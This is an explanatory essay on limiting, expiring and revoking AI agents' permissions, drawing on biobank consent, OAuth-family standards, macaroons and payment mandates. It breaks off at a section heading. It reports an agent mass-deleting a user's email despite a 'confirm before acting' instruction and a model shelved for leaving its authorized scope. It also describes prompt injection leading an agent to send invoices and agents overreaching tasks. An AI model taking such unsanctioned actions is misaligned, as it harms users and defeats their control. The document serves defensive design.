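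In the summer of 2024, Apple's test versions of macOS Sequoia required users to confirm every week that certain apps could keep recording the screen. After complaints, Apple changed this to once a month before the public release in September. A later update reduced the prompts for apps that people used regularly. Someone with three screen-recording apps would have received 156 requests a year under the weekly schedule and 36 under the monthly one. Screen recording is a serious permission because it can expose anything on display, but a person who uses the same recording app every day gains little from confirming it each week.

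Apple's revision and Google's design both suggest that regular use of an app is decent evidence that a person still wants it. Software can therefore limit its requests to permissions she seems to have forgotten.

### How biobanks renew consent

Biobanks usually renew consent after an event rather than on a fixed schedule. The clearest example is a child donor reaching adulthood. A parent gives permission because the child can't yet decide, and that reason no longer applies once the child grows up. In its guidance, the US Office for Human Research Protections tells researchers to seek the donor's own consent at that point if they continue to study identifiable samples or data.

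Some of these donors will have moved or won't reply. An ethics board can waive the requirement, but only if, among other conditions, the research poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. The research then continues without an answer, as it would after a notice, but a board makes that decision rather than the researcher who wants the samples.

Something similar happens at work when an employee takes over a colleague's agent. The colleague chose the allow rules, perhaps for different customers or a different level of seniority. Asking the new user to confirm them would be more useful than waiting for a 90-day period to run out.

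Biobanks also fail to renew consent after some important changes. In Rothstein and colleagues' example, nobody asks the 25-year-old for consent again when her health records become sensitive. An agent's permission to use a folder has the same gap. Software could ask again when a sensitive file first appears in the folder, but it would have to inspect the files to detect one.

### From access to action

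These systems mostly govern access to data, but agents can also take actions. Harm from unwanted data access tends to build up as a company collects more, so a shorter permission period limits it fairly directly. A shorter period gives less protection against harmful actions, because an agent can do all its damage in one tool call on the first day.

An unwanted permission to make one payment of up to $50 a day could cost $2,250 if it lasts 45 days and about $9,100 if it lasts half a year. Quarterly renewal reduces the possible loss, but a total limit of $200 would reduce it more. A payment permission should also end when the agent has used it up, whatever the date. The permission for the work trip's $560 budget could end this way, and the user would never see a renewal request.

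A lapsed permission also has different consequences for an agent than for a budgeting app. When the app loses access, its figures go out of date until the customer reconnects. An agent whose payment permission lapses halfway through the work trip might leave the user with a non-refundable train ticket and nowhere to sleep. Before the agent starts a task with several connected steps, the software should check that the necessary permissions will last and ask the user to extend any that won't.

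Current agent products offer little direct evidence about how long a permission should last. Neither Microsoft's Windows preview nor ConLeash lets a user grant a permission for a single day. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer lasted until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently within the project for a shell command. That seems the wrong way round for commands that can do lasting damage, since programmers can usually reverse edits through version control. Designers can enforce an expiry time through credentials, so the larger obstacle is the lack of evidence about which periods users find acceptable.

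The UK's open banking rule is the most promising model, because it applies to access that the customer didn't actively request. Likewise, a user could review the permissions that her agent uses on its own initiative and skip renewal for those she regularly exercises herself. Permissions to send, spend or delete should probably lapse if she doesn't respond. Permission to read low-risk data could continue with a notice, as Australian consents do between yearly renewals.

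The wording of the renewal request would need to change, however. Earlier UK guidance from Open Banking advised providers to make clear that renewal only extended access and didn't change anything else, such as the data covered or its purpose. A company can't honestly tell an agent's user the same thing if it has replaced the model or if a tool has gained new functions. The request should list those changes and what the agent has done with the permission since the last renewal. For example, "Used 14 times to reply to your team, and once to write to someone new" would help the user decide whether to renew.

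Regulators are starting to consider standing permission for payments as well as data. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) proposes a right for payment firms to lodge with a customer's bank her mandate for a series of payments. It also asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for AI agents. The government has already committed to revoking the existing authentication regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. If the new rules require renewal, the FCA could ask firms to record why customers leave at that point, which the 20–40% figure does not show.

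## How are limited, expiring permissions written into credentials?

An expiry date or a spending limit is reliable only if something other than the agent's model enforces it. In February 2026, for example, Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She told it to "confirm before acting", but it began mass-deleting her email. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop by instant message. The messages didn't stop it, so she had to run to the computer.

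Yue had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue's real inbox was too large for the safety instructions from the trial. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects". Agent software often compacts a conversation that is too long for the model by replacing the older part with a summary, which can leave out an instruction.

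Her instruction existed only in the text the model received. If the agent's access had covered reading and labelling mail but not deleting it, the mail service would have refused every deletion, regardless of what the model had lost track of. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

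The same problem arises if a user pastes her card number into the conversation and tells the agent to stay within budget. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) advise against this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, because keeping to the budget then depends on the model behaving as expected and resisting attacks. They recommend that a booking service store the card and enforce an explicit limit. The agent then needs a credential, a digitally protected token that specifies who may do what, within which limits and until when.

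### Access tokens and scopes

Most online services that share data with other apps already use a standard called OAuth 2.0. If the work-trip agent needs to read the user's calendar, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent's software sends the user to the calendar company's authorization server, with a list of "scopes" it wants, such as reading events.
2. She logs in there and approves the request. The agent never receives her password.
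3. The authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters linked to the approved scopes and an expiry time.
4. The agent's software sends the token with each request. The calendar service checks that the token is valid and covers what the agent wants to do.
5. When the token expires, the software can often use a second one, called a refresh token, to get a replacement without asking her.

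A user's permission can outlast an access token, which may last only an hour. If the software can keep refreshing the token, the permission continues until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that one app will contact one service, while an agent may act hours later and pass work through several services. The review concludes that developers using unmodified OAuth must either let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a broad, permanent key. That conclusion seems too strong for simple tasks. As South and colleagues point out, OAuth was designed to let apps keep access while the user is offline, and an agent can get access to a calendar much as any other app does. The criticism is more convincing when one agent hands work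 to another.

A related standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets one device request authorization and the user approve it on another. An agent running on a company's server could therefore ask for approval on the user's phone.

### Limits more exact than "read" and "write"

A scope is usually a short label, which is enough for "read my profile" but not for "pay this hotel up to $180". Defining a separate scope for each amount and merchant would soon make the list unmanageable.

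Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replace the label with a structured description. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the specification in May 2023 as a Proposed Standard. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) gives the example of a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows the user these details when asking for consent. The server and the payment service then enforce what the user approved.

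Each description has a type, such as "payment initiation", which determines the fields it may contain. The standard offers five common fields, covering locations, actions, kinds of data, a specific resource and levels of privilege. None is a spending limit, so a payment service has to define that field itself. An authorization server must reject a request containing a type or field it doesn't recognize. If it ignored an unfamiliar "total limit" field instead, it would issue a token with no total limit.

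A description covers every combination of the values it lists. If it lists "read" and "write" as actions and "mail" and "files" as data, it covers reading and writing both mail and files. A user who wants her agent to read files and write mail, but not change the files, needs two descriptions. A developer who misses this rule could easily request too much access.

The standard doesn't provide a general way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. Permission to write includes permission to read in some services but not in others, so an authorization server needs code with comparison rules for each type of request it handles. ConLeash could compare permissions automatically because its designers had fixed the order of its labels.

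*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes two additions. Services would publish descriptions of the authorization types they accept, so that apps could form valid requests. A service could also answer a request that lacks sufficient authorization with an error called `insufficient_authorization_details` and a description of the authorization it needs. On the work trip, a hotel service could return this error when the agent tries to book a third night, and the agent's software could show the user the missing permission. That would support just-in-time re-consent without relying on the model to detect that it has reached the limit of its permissions. But the service writes the description, so the software should also show how it differs from what the user has already approved, in case it covers more than one extra night.

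### Recording who acts for whom

If an agent uses the user's own token, the hotel sees only the user. Its records don't show whether she made a booking, her agent made it, or a second agent made it on the first one's behalf. The technical term for this is impersonation, even if she wanted the agent to act.

In token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, the agent's software sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. The server can then issue a new token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the "actor". If a trip-planning agent hands over to a hotel-booking agent, a further exchange can name the hotel agent as the current actor and list the trip agent as an earlier one.

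The chain of actors helps trace mistakes because it shows which agents held the authority, though not why they used it as they did. Jenkins and colleagues observe that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the decisive event happened earlier, in a delegated subtask, and that another company may control the logs. Under RFC 8693, a service bases its access decision on the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information.

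Token exchange doesn't guarantee narrower permissions either, because the scope of the new token depends on the authorization server's policy. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the login standard OpenID Connect, would require services to check the whole delegation chain and would prevent agents from passing on more permissions than they hold. It also recommends a time limit on each delegation and allows services to cap the number of steps in the chain.

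### Tying a token to its holder

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. This is risky with agents because they often keep many credentials in one place. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found that misconfigured OpenClaw installations exposed a file containing every credential the agent used. Krebs on Security reported that a quick search found hundreds of such installations online.

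Proof of possession makes a stolen token harder to use. In one version, DPoP (RFC 9449, published in 2023), the agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For every request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's address, method and time. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint, and a thief who has only the token can't produce that signature.

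An older method, mutual TLS, uses a certificate on the connection itself. Both methods fail if the thief also gets the private key, and the exposed OpenClaw files included signing keys. Neither helps when prompt injection causes the real agent to make a bad request, because the agent's software will sign it like any other.

*AI Identity* describes credential vaults, which hold the real credentials and give agents only a reference to them. An agent that has never received a card number can't reveal it. But it can still use the card through the vault, so the vault needs spending limits too.

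### Macaroons, which a holder can narrow

With the standards above, an agent normally has to go back to an authorization server to get a narrower token, but macaroons let it make one itself. *Macaroons*, a 2014 conference paper by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, describes a credential with a list of limits, called caveats, and a signature that changes each time someone adds a caveat.

The signature uses HMAC, a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Someone who has the key can compute the code easily, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. Let *K* be a secret key known only to the service that issues the credential, *id* the credential's identifier, and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ the limits. The signatures are

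*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

…

*s*ₙ = HMAC(*s*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ).

The credential contains the identifier, all the limits and only the last signature, *s*ₙ. To add a limit, the holder computes HMAC(*s*ₙ, *c*ₙ₊₁), with *s*ₙ as the key. She then passes on the longer list with the new signature in place of the old one. To remove the last limit, the recipient would need the earlier signature, which isn't in the credential and can't be recovered from the new one. If the recipient deletes a limit from the list, the signature no longer matches.

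Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a storage service. The first macaroon allows access to everything and has a signature they abbreviate as 90..fc. Adding the restriction "only chunks 100 to 500" changes the signature to f5..30, and adding "only reading" changes it to 0a..9f. Someone who receives the last version can't regain write access, because that would require the earlier signature, f5..30.

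When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from its secret key and checks every limit. Since all of them must hold, adding a limit can never widen the credential. Adding "payments up to $1,000" to a macaroon that already has "payments up to $200" leaves the maximum at $200. A holder who adds a limit before passing on a copy still has the original, so the new limit restricts only the recipient.

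Some caveats require fresh proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues consider this their main innovation, and give as one example a service that checks whether a credential has been revoked. A user could require proof that she had approved a payment on her phone within the last five minutes. The credential would then include the rule about when to ask for her approval, and an agent that ignored the rule could not make the payment.

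Macaroons have some practical drawbacks. Only the issuing service can verify the usual version, because verification requires that service's secret key. Macaroons also have no formal standard. In a presentation on macaroons, Madden (2024) describes the most common software library as quirky and not widely liked. He also shows how to combine macaroons with OAuth by using familiar token fields, such as scope, expiry and key binding, as caveats. If a token has several expiry times, the earliest applies.

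### A credential for the work trip

The user's original limits came to $560. Suppose she allows $600 to leave room for taxes, with at most $200 per payment. Her payment service issues the credential below, and the trip agent then makes a narrower copy for an agent that only books hotels.

| Field | Trip agent's credential | Copy for the hotel-booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for | The user | The user |
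| Agent | Trip agent | Hotel-booking agent |
| Permitted actions | Make, check and cancel payments | Make and check payments |
| Merchant types | Passenger rail and hotels | Hotels |
| Limit per payment | $200 | $180 |
| Limit in total | $600 | $360, which also counts towards the $600 |
| Expires | Friday, 6 p.m. | Tuesday, 6 p.m. |

Each limit stays the same or gets narrower, but the agent's name changes, which takes some care with macaroons. If the original had a caveat requiring the trip agent's key, the copy would keep that caveat, and the hotel-booking agent couldn't use the copy. The trip agent could instead hold an original that isn't tied to a key, preferably in a vault, and add a caveat to each copy requiring the key of the agent that will use it. Or it could ask the payment service for a new token through token exchange.

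Suppose the agents attempt three payments on Monday. The hotel charges for each night separately and adds the whole stay's $25 tax to the second night's charge.

| Payment | Merchant type | Limit per payment | Total spent if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip agent pays $150 for the rail ticket | Rail, allowed | Within $200 | $150 | Accepted |
| Hotel-booking agent pays $170 for the first night | Hotel, allowed | Within $180 | $320 | Accepted |
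| Hotel-booking agent pays $195 for the second night and tax | Hotel, allowed | Over $180 | $515 | Refused |

The last payment fits the user's budget, and she would probably approve it. The trip agent's own credential also covers it, since $195 is below $200 and the new total would be below $600. But if the trip agent pays whatever the hotel-booking agent requests, the narrower copy gives little protection. Someone who misled the hotel-booking agent could get around its limits by having it send the bill to the trip agent. The trip agent's software should at least check the request against the task or show it to the user.

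The per-payment limit can also block a harmless booking. If the hotel had charged for both nights at once, the $340 charge would have exceeded both agents' limits, even though she had agreed to the price. She could set a higher limit for hotels if the credential allows different limits for different merchant types.

### Where to keep the running total

Suppose the trip agent does pay the $195, bringing the shared total to $515. The host then moves the meeting, and the hotel-booking agent tries to pay $170 for a third night. This payment would raise the hotel-booking agent's own spending from $170 to $340, which is within its $360 limit, but it would also raise the shared total to $685, which is over the shared limit.

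For a payment of amount *a* by the hotel-booking agent, the payment service therefore has to check that

*a* ≤ 180, *H* + *a* ≤ 360 and *T* + *a* ≤ 600.

*H* is what this agent has already spent with its copy, and *T* is what everyone has spent under the original credential. The credential can contain the limits, but the payment service has to keep track of *H* and *T*, because a copy doesn't change when another agent later spends money. The service has to record *T* under the original's identifier. If each agent's spending counted only towards its own limit, the two could spend $600 and $360, or $960 in total.

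*ERC-8356* (Uribe, 2026), a draft standard for data consent, proposes recording permissions on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A permission can have a maximum number of uses, but only the person or agent who received it updates the count. As Uribe acknowledges, someone who never reports a use has an effectively unlimited permission. Uribe has an interest in the proposal because he founded GenoBank.io, a biobank platform whose patients grant researchers access to their data.

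The payment service also has to handle simultaneous requests. After the first two payments, the total is $320. If the trip agent requests $195 and the hotel-booking agent requests $170 at the same moment, each payment passes by itself, but together they bring the total to $685. The service must check the total and reserve the money in one step, so that it checks the later request against the reduced balance.

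To enforce a limit on total spending, one service has to see every payment. If the rail company and the hotel each check the credential separately, neither knows what the other has charged. The user's card issuer or digital wallet is better placed to track the total. That service also needs a rule for refunds. Restoring the refunded amount to the limit lets the agent rebook after a cancellation, but any cancellation fee should still count toward the total.

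Uribe's draft requires that a narrower copy never exceed its parent in scope, permitted operations, purpose, expiry or number of uses. But an earlier version of his software had a flaw that let a copy get around the limit on scope. The flawed versions are still on the blockchain, and he can't disable them. Developers therefore have to test every field for ways around the rule.

### Credentials designed for agents

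South and colleagues propose three tokens that build on existing login systems. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations, and a third, the delegation token, links the agent to the user. The user signs the delegation token, which should include an expiry time or a way to check for revocation. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an agent, who the agent acts for, and what it may do.

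Describing an agent's limitations may be as useful as describing its permissions. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal designed as if the agent could do everything the doctor can. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the written records, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that it didn't use everything. If the agent's token had specified that the agent handled only text, the portal could have sent the video to a person. The example illustrates a design argument and isn't evidence that portals would use the information.

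In January 2025, South and colleagues criticized the Model Context Protocol for offering only optional access controls and no broader identity management. Later that year, new versions of the protocol added authorization based on OAuth. Under the June 2025 version, a client must specify which server a token is for, and a server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it. A server also may not pass the client's token on to another service. These rules reduce the damage a careless or malicious tool provider can do with a token. However, authorization is still optional, and the protocol doesn't define a spending limit, so a payment tool would have to provide its own.

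The most detailed proposals are for payments. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records called mandates. When the user is present, she signs a cart mandate for particular items at a particular price, which resembles specific consent. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The first published format also had a field for requiring that purchases be refundable, which the work-trip user forgot to consider. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved.

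A signed mandate is good evidence of what the user agreed to if she later disputes a charge. The wallet or card issuer still has to keep a running total of charges, because the mandate doesn't include one.

Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect and CIBA, published a paper on identity management for agents. According to the paper, existing standards are workable for simple cases within one organization, but problems arise when agents cross between organizations or delegate to other agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity and authorization. At the IETF in June 2026, Zehavi revised the draft on authorization types and errors.

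The names of these documents can make drafts look more settled than they are. OIDC-A, for example, has the version number 1.0 but is only a proposal.

| Status | Work |
|---|---|
| Published standards | OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, CIBA, token exchange, mutual TLS, DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests |
| Published specifications for agents | Model Context Protocol authorization, AP2 |
| Drafts and proposals | Zehavi's additions, ERC-8356, OIDC-A, the three tokens from South and colleagues |
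| In use without a formal standard | Macaroons |

OAuth and OpenID Connect are widely supported, but not every service accepts Rich Authorization Requests, even though the standard has been published. A developer who wants to use them has to check whether the particular bank or hotel service accepts them. Until it does, something else, such as a wallet or virtual card, has to enforce the $200 spending limit.

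### What the fields can't express

The hotel-booking agent could also use its credential to pay for a $120 spa treatment at the hotel, or for a room two hours from the meeting. A payment service checks the merchant, the amount and the date, none of which shows whether a purchase serves the trip.

South and colleagues distinguish between resource scoping, which limits what an agent can use, and task scoping, which limits what it may do for the user. They recommend resource limits as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce them reliably. These limits keep unnecessary resources out of the agent's reach, but they don't help with the spa treatment, because the agent needs to be able to pay the hotel.

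South and colleagues suggest using a language model to turn ordinary instructions into resource limits. In their example, a user lets the agent read and change folders about "projectAlpha" but not folders with financial information. The model lists the project's folders, excludes one called "financials2023", and gives the user the list to correct before the agent acts. This is better than leaving the agent to interpret her instructions each time. But like any folder permission, the list also covers files added to those folders later, such as a colleague's budget. They left testing the translation to future work.

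Uribe's draft tries to include purpose directly by giving each permission a code for an approved purpose and requiring a matching code in each request. The draft also separates five operations that "read" and "write" would not distinguish: retrieving data, querying it without retrieving it, deriving something new from it, exporting it, and using it to train a model. These distinctions are valuable, and a service that keeps the data on its own computers can enforce some of them. The purpose check is weaker because the person or agent making the request supplies the code. A researcher could declare an approved cancer study, retrieve the data, and then use it to study ancestry.

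An agent may also declare the wrong purpose by mistake. If a hidden instruction leads it to conclude that the hotel needs the user's recent invoices, it could label the request "hotel booking", and credible software records would show a booking in progress. An automated reviewer or the user still has to judge whether hotels need invoices.

The delegation token from South and colleagues can include a summary of the agent's goal, such as "two nights near the meeting". This could help a hotel offer suitable rooms and perhaps notice that a spa treatment is unrelated, but the hotel has little reason to refuse the sale. It could also learn more than the user wants, since seeing her limit of $180 a night tells it what she is willing to pay. Some digital credentials let the holder reveal only selected details, so the hotel could confirm that the agent may book a room without seeing her budget.

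Separate credentials can keep a user's work and personal information apart. South and colleagues suggest one for a work assistant and another for a personal assistant, so that a service can reject an attempt to use work documents to fill in a personal form. This works when the personal assistant tries to open the work documents, because it has the wrong credential. But if one agent holds both credentials and has already read the documents, the personal service receives a valid personal credential, which doesn't show where the information in the form came from.

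## What can withdrawing a permission undo?

A user can revoke a credential before it expires, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. Biobanks face the same problem when donors withdraw consent. *The evolution of withdrawal* (2014) observes that the traditional right to leave a study "at any time" has practical limits once research depends on networks of linked samples and data.

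### What donors can take back

UK Biobank offers its participants three ways to withdraw:

- "No further contact" means that UK Biobank stops contacting them but keeps using their samples and data, and continues to collect information from their health records.
- "No further access" also ends the collection of new information, but researchers can still use what UK Biobank already has.
- "No further use" means that UK Biobank destroys the samples and information it holds.

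Few people choose any of these options. About 10,000 of UK Biobank's roughly 500,000 participants have asked for no further contact, and about 2,000 have withdrawn fully (UK Biobank, 2026).

Even full withdrawal doesn't undo everything. Our Future Health, another UK research programme, tells participants in *How can I leave the programme?* that it can't remove them from research that has already started, or from data sets it prepared for release before they left.

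Withdrawal can also take time to reach researchers. Since 2024, UK Biobank has required most new projects to analyse its data on an online platform instead of downloading it. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains that from October 2025 researchers could choose to remove withdrawn participants from their projects. The company running the platform planned to enforce removal from April 2026, after a grace period and at least two weeks' notice. The notice gives researchers time to plan, because removal takes a day or two and temporarily cuts them off from some files, but it also means that a withdrawn participant's data could stay in a project for weeks.

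### Four stages of an action

Suppose the user changes her mind about the work trip on Monday evening and revokes all the agent's permissions. The effect depends on how far each action has got.

| Stage | On the work trip | What revoking does | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | Booking a third hotel night | Prevents it, once the services refuse the credential | Nothing |
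| Under way | A $170 payment the agent has just sent | Stops it only if the payment service hasn't accepted it | Check whether it went through |
| Completed and reversible | The refundable hotel booking | Nothing | Cancel before the hotel's deadline |
| Completed and irreversible | The message to the host | Nothing | Send a correction |

The agent also needs permission to cancel the hotel. If she revokes everything at once, she has to find the booking and cancel it herself. It would often be better to reduce the agent's permissions to checking and cancelling existing bookings, then end those too once it has finished. UK Biobank participants have a similar choice between partial and full withdrawal. Agent products could offer a "cancel what you can, then stop" button, though the user would need to see the list of cancellations first.

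Reversing a payment doesn't erase it either. A refund is a second transaction, which depends on the merchant's terms and may leave her paying a fee. Jenkins and colleagues add that even a transaction a service has rolled back can leave lasting traces. For example, the hotel may return her money but still have a record of when she planned to be away from home.

### Revocation delay

An agent may even start new actions after the user revokes its permission. Many services check an access token by verifying the issuer's signature and the expiry time, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but it doesn't detect revocation, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

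If an agent makes *r* calls a minute and its token has *L* minutes left, the agent can make up to *r* × *L* more calls. At ten calls a minute, a new 15-minute token allows up to 150. If the user revokes it at a random point in its life, the average is 75.

| Token lifetime | Most calls after revocation | Average calls after revocation | Replacement tokens per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 5 | 60 |
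| 5 minutes | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| 15 minutes | 150 | 75 | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 300 | 1 |

These figures assume that revocation also cancels the refresh token. If it doesn't, the short lifetime gives no protection.

The harm depends on what the calls do. Another 150 searches for train times would hardly matter, but sending 150 emails could be very embarrassing. A total spending limit still applies during the delay, so if the agents have spent $320 of their $600, they can spend at most another $280, however many calls they make.

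### Stopping the agent sooner

Shorter token lifetimes are the simplest remedy. The software can renew tokens automatically, so the user doesn't see more prompts. However, the issuer has to handle more requests, and if it is unavailable for a few minutes, agents with one-minute tokens stop mid-task. Some delay also remains, during which an agent can make a harmful payment with a single call.

A live status check removes most of the delay. The service checks the token with the issuer before each call, using a standard OAuth method called token introspection. AC4A, the system that attaches permissions to resources, makes a comparable check inside the agent's software, and Sharma and Grossman give users a dashboard for removing permissions. A removed permission should therefore stop working at the next call.

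Live checks also have drawbacks. An agent making ten calls a minute needs 600 checks an hour, compared with four renewals an hour for a 15-minute token. Each call must wait for the issuer's response, and the issuer can see when and where the agent is working. If the issuer doesn't respond, the service must either refuse the call or accept a token that the user may have revoked. A service can save time by reusing each response for 30 seconds, but that allows up to five more calls after revocation.

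For payments, a live check adds very little work, because the payment service can look for a revocation when it checks the running total.

The third method is to stop the agent's running program. This works even when the services haven't been notified of the revocation. But it doesn't cancel requests that services have already received. It also leaves the tokens valid, so another agent or a thief with a copy can still use them. In an emergency, the user should therefore both stop the program and revoke the credentials.

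Stopping everything can disrupt work that has nothing to do with the problem. When UK Biobank learned that someone had offered participants' data for sale, it suspended its platform on 23 April 2026 and ended every analysis in progress. It told 28,582 researchers that the platform would reopen in early May, a prediction its oversight committee later called unrealistic. Researchers reported that they had missed, or might miss, thesis and conference deadlines, though most of them presumably had nothing to do with the leak. The suspension still seems reasonable, because the platform had no check that would have stopped other people from exporting data in the same way. A user of AI agents can often be more selective, for example by stopping the agent that books hotels while another continues to manage her calendar.

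### Other agents in the chain

If the user revokes the trip agent's credential, the hotel-booking agent's narrower copy should stop working too. The payment service can disable both because it already links them.

The result of revoking a token is less certain when agents have exchanged it for new ones. The token exchange standard lets implementers decide whether the new tokens are revoked too. If they aren't, the delays can add up.

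Suppose the user revokes the trip agent's permission just after it gets a 15-minute token. Shortly before the token expires, the trip agent exchanges it at another company's server, which has no record of the revocation. The hotel-booking agent gets a new 15-minute token and, shortly before that one expires, exchanges it for a third agent's token. The last token expires about 45 minutes after the revocation, and at ten calls a minute the three agents could make about 450 calls in that time. All access would end within 15 minutes if no exchanged token could outlast the one it came from.

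A second agent may also have instructions that it can carry out without the user's credential. Jenkins and colleagues warn that it may continue, assuming that she still consents. They add that without a clearly defined scope, consent can spread indefinitely and involve people with parties they never meant to authorize. They didn't measure how often this happens, but an agent that delegates tasks without recording who received them can't tell every recipient to stop.

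### People who already have the data

Revoking a credential can't delete a passport scan that the hotel has saved. UK Biobank has this problem on a much larger scale. Before it restricted downloads in 2024, it let about 1,500 institutions take copies of its data on condition that they delete the copies after their projects. By June 2026, about 700 had not confirmed the deletion.

Some researchers had also accidentally published participants' data with their analysis code, which allowed others to copy it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said it was "too late already" to audit the deletion of data leaked online. UK Biobank's chief executive later said that most researchers had complied with the deletion requirements, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research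 platform following major data breach*. Some remained barred because they had not removed data from their private code repositories.

UK Biobank did know which institutions had downloaded the data, and it could audit them under its contracts. The user of an agent may not know who has her passport scan, and she probably has no right to inspect the hotel's computers. With a record of what the agent sent, and to whom, she would at least know where to send deletion requests.

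Letting others work with data without giving them a copy reduces the problem. UK Biobank's platform was meant to work this way, but UK Biobank believes the data offered for sale in April came from the platform. In two of the three cases, someone used a registered researcher's account to export the data. UK Biobank has therefore added a check on everything that researchers download.

In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) uses the incident to argue that oversight should continue after a biobank approves access. He recommends linking safeguards such as audit logs to institutions accountable for how people later use the data. That would help prevent misuse, but it wouldn't retrieve copies that had already leaked. Of about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank set out to contact about the leak, 158 had confirmed a withdrawal by 22 May. Most of those 158 chose "no further use",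 which can keep their data out of future research but can't remove it from an exported file.

The agent also keeps some of what it reads. If the user revokes its access to her calendar, the effect is similar to UK Biobank's "no further access", because the agent can't open the calendar again but may still have what it learned. Sharma and Grossman point out that an agent allowed to see only the current week might infer next week's events from entries marked "weekly". It could still make that inference after she removes the permission.

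An equivalent of "no further use" for agents would require deleting the information from the conversation, any summaries and the agent's saved memory. Jenkins and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because an agent's memories can become mixed with the information it needs to keep working.

### Countdowns and undo periods

Revocation works best before an action is complete, so designers could delay completion with a countdown or give users time to undo the action afterward. Yan proposed both for reversible actions but included neither in the experiment on standing rules, so it is unknown whether people supervising an agent would catch overreach in time.

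Some ordinary products already have similar features. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds, while the sender is still looking at the screen, and can't recall it after that. The rewind feature that Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025 let users restore files that the agent had changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands. These products show that such features are practical, but not how well they work when an agent acts while its user is asleep or doing something else.

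If she checks the agent's activity every *d* minutes and can cancel an action within *w* minutes, her chance of looking in time is *w* / *d*, as long as *w* is no greater than *d*. If she checks hourly, her chance of catching a 30-second countdown is less than 1%. Someone who checks daily will look within a hotel's 24-hour cancellation period, but she may still miss the mistake.

A countdown also treats silence as agreement. This is fairly safe for reversible actions, but she needs a countdown least for those. For irreversible actions, such as sending the passport scan, an ordinary permission prompt is safer because it waits for an answer. A countdown might suit a message that is neither urgent nor sensitive, and an hour would be more useful than ten seconds. Using one for every action would soon become tiresome, since ten seconds on each of 40 actions adds nearly seven minutes.

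An undo period usually depends on the other party. The agent's software can't make a hotel accept a late cancellation, but it can choose refundable bookings when possible and show the user the deadline. Refundable bookings may cost more. Suppose a room for two nights costs $340 if refundable and $300 if not. The refundable booking is cheaper on average if the chance that the user will cancel in time is above about 12%, including the chance that she cancels because she notices the agent has booked the wrong hotel.

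## If an action falls within a permission, has the user agreed to it?

Even if a user's settings allowed an action her agent took, the company behind the agent can't show that she agreed to it just by pointing to those settings when she complains.

An "always allow" setting can lead people to confuse three questions: whether the agent had access, whether the task called for the action, and whether the user wanted it. On the work trip, the answers can differ.

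| Action | Did the agent have access? | Did the task call for it? | Did she want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the $150 rail ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels dinner with her colleague through the calendar | Yes | Yes | No, she wanted to phone him first |
| Accepts an invitation to an unrelated lunch that it finds in her inbox | Yes | No | Yes, she would have accepted |
| Forwards her invoices to a stranger | Yes | No | No |
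| Tries to book a third night, which would exceed her budget | No | Yes | Yes |

The lunch is overreach even though she is happy to go. Such cases may be common, since participants in Yan's study approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about under their own "ask" rules. The cancelled dinner is the opposite case, because the agent stayed within the task and she still had reason to object.

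Agreeing to an action is different from wanting it. A user can agree to a hotel within her limits and dislike the one she gets. She can also want something she never agreed to, so correctly predicting her answer doesn't amount to consent. Whether she agreed depends on what she accepted when she set the permission, and ethicists disagree about how much she had to understand at that point.

### The case that a standing permission is consent

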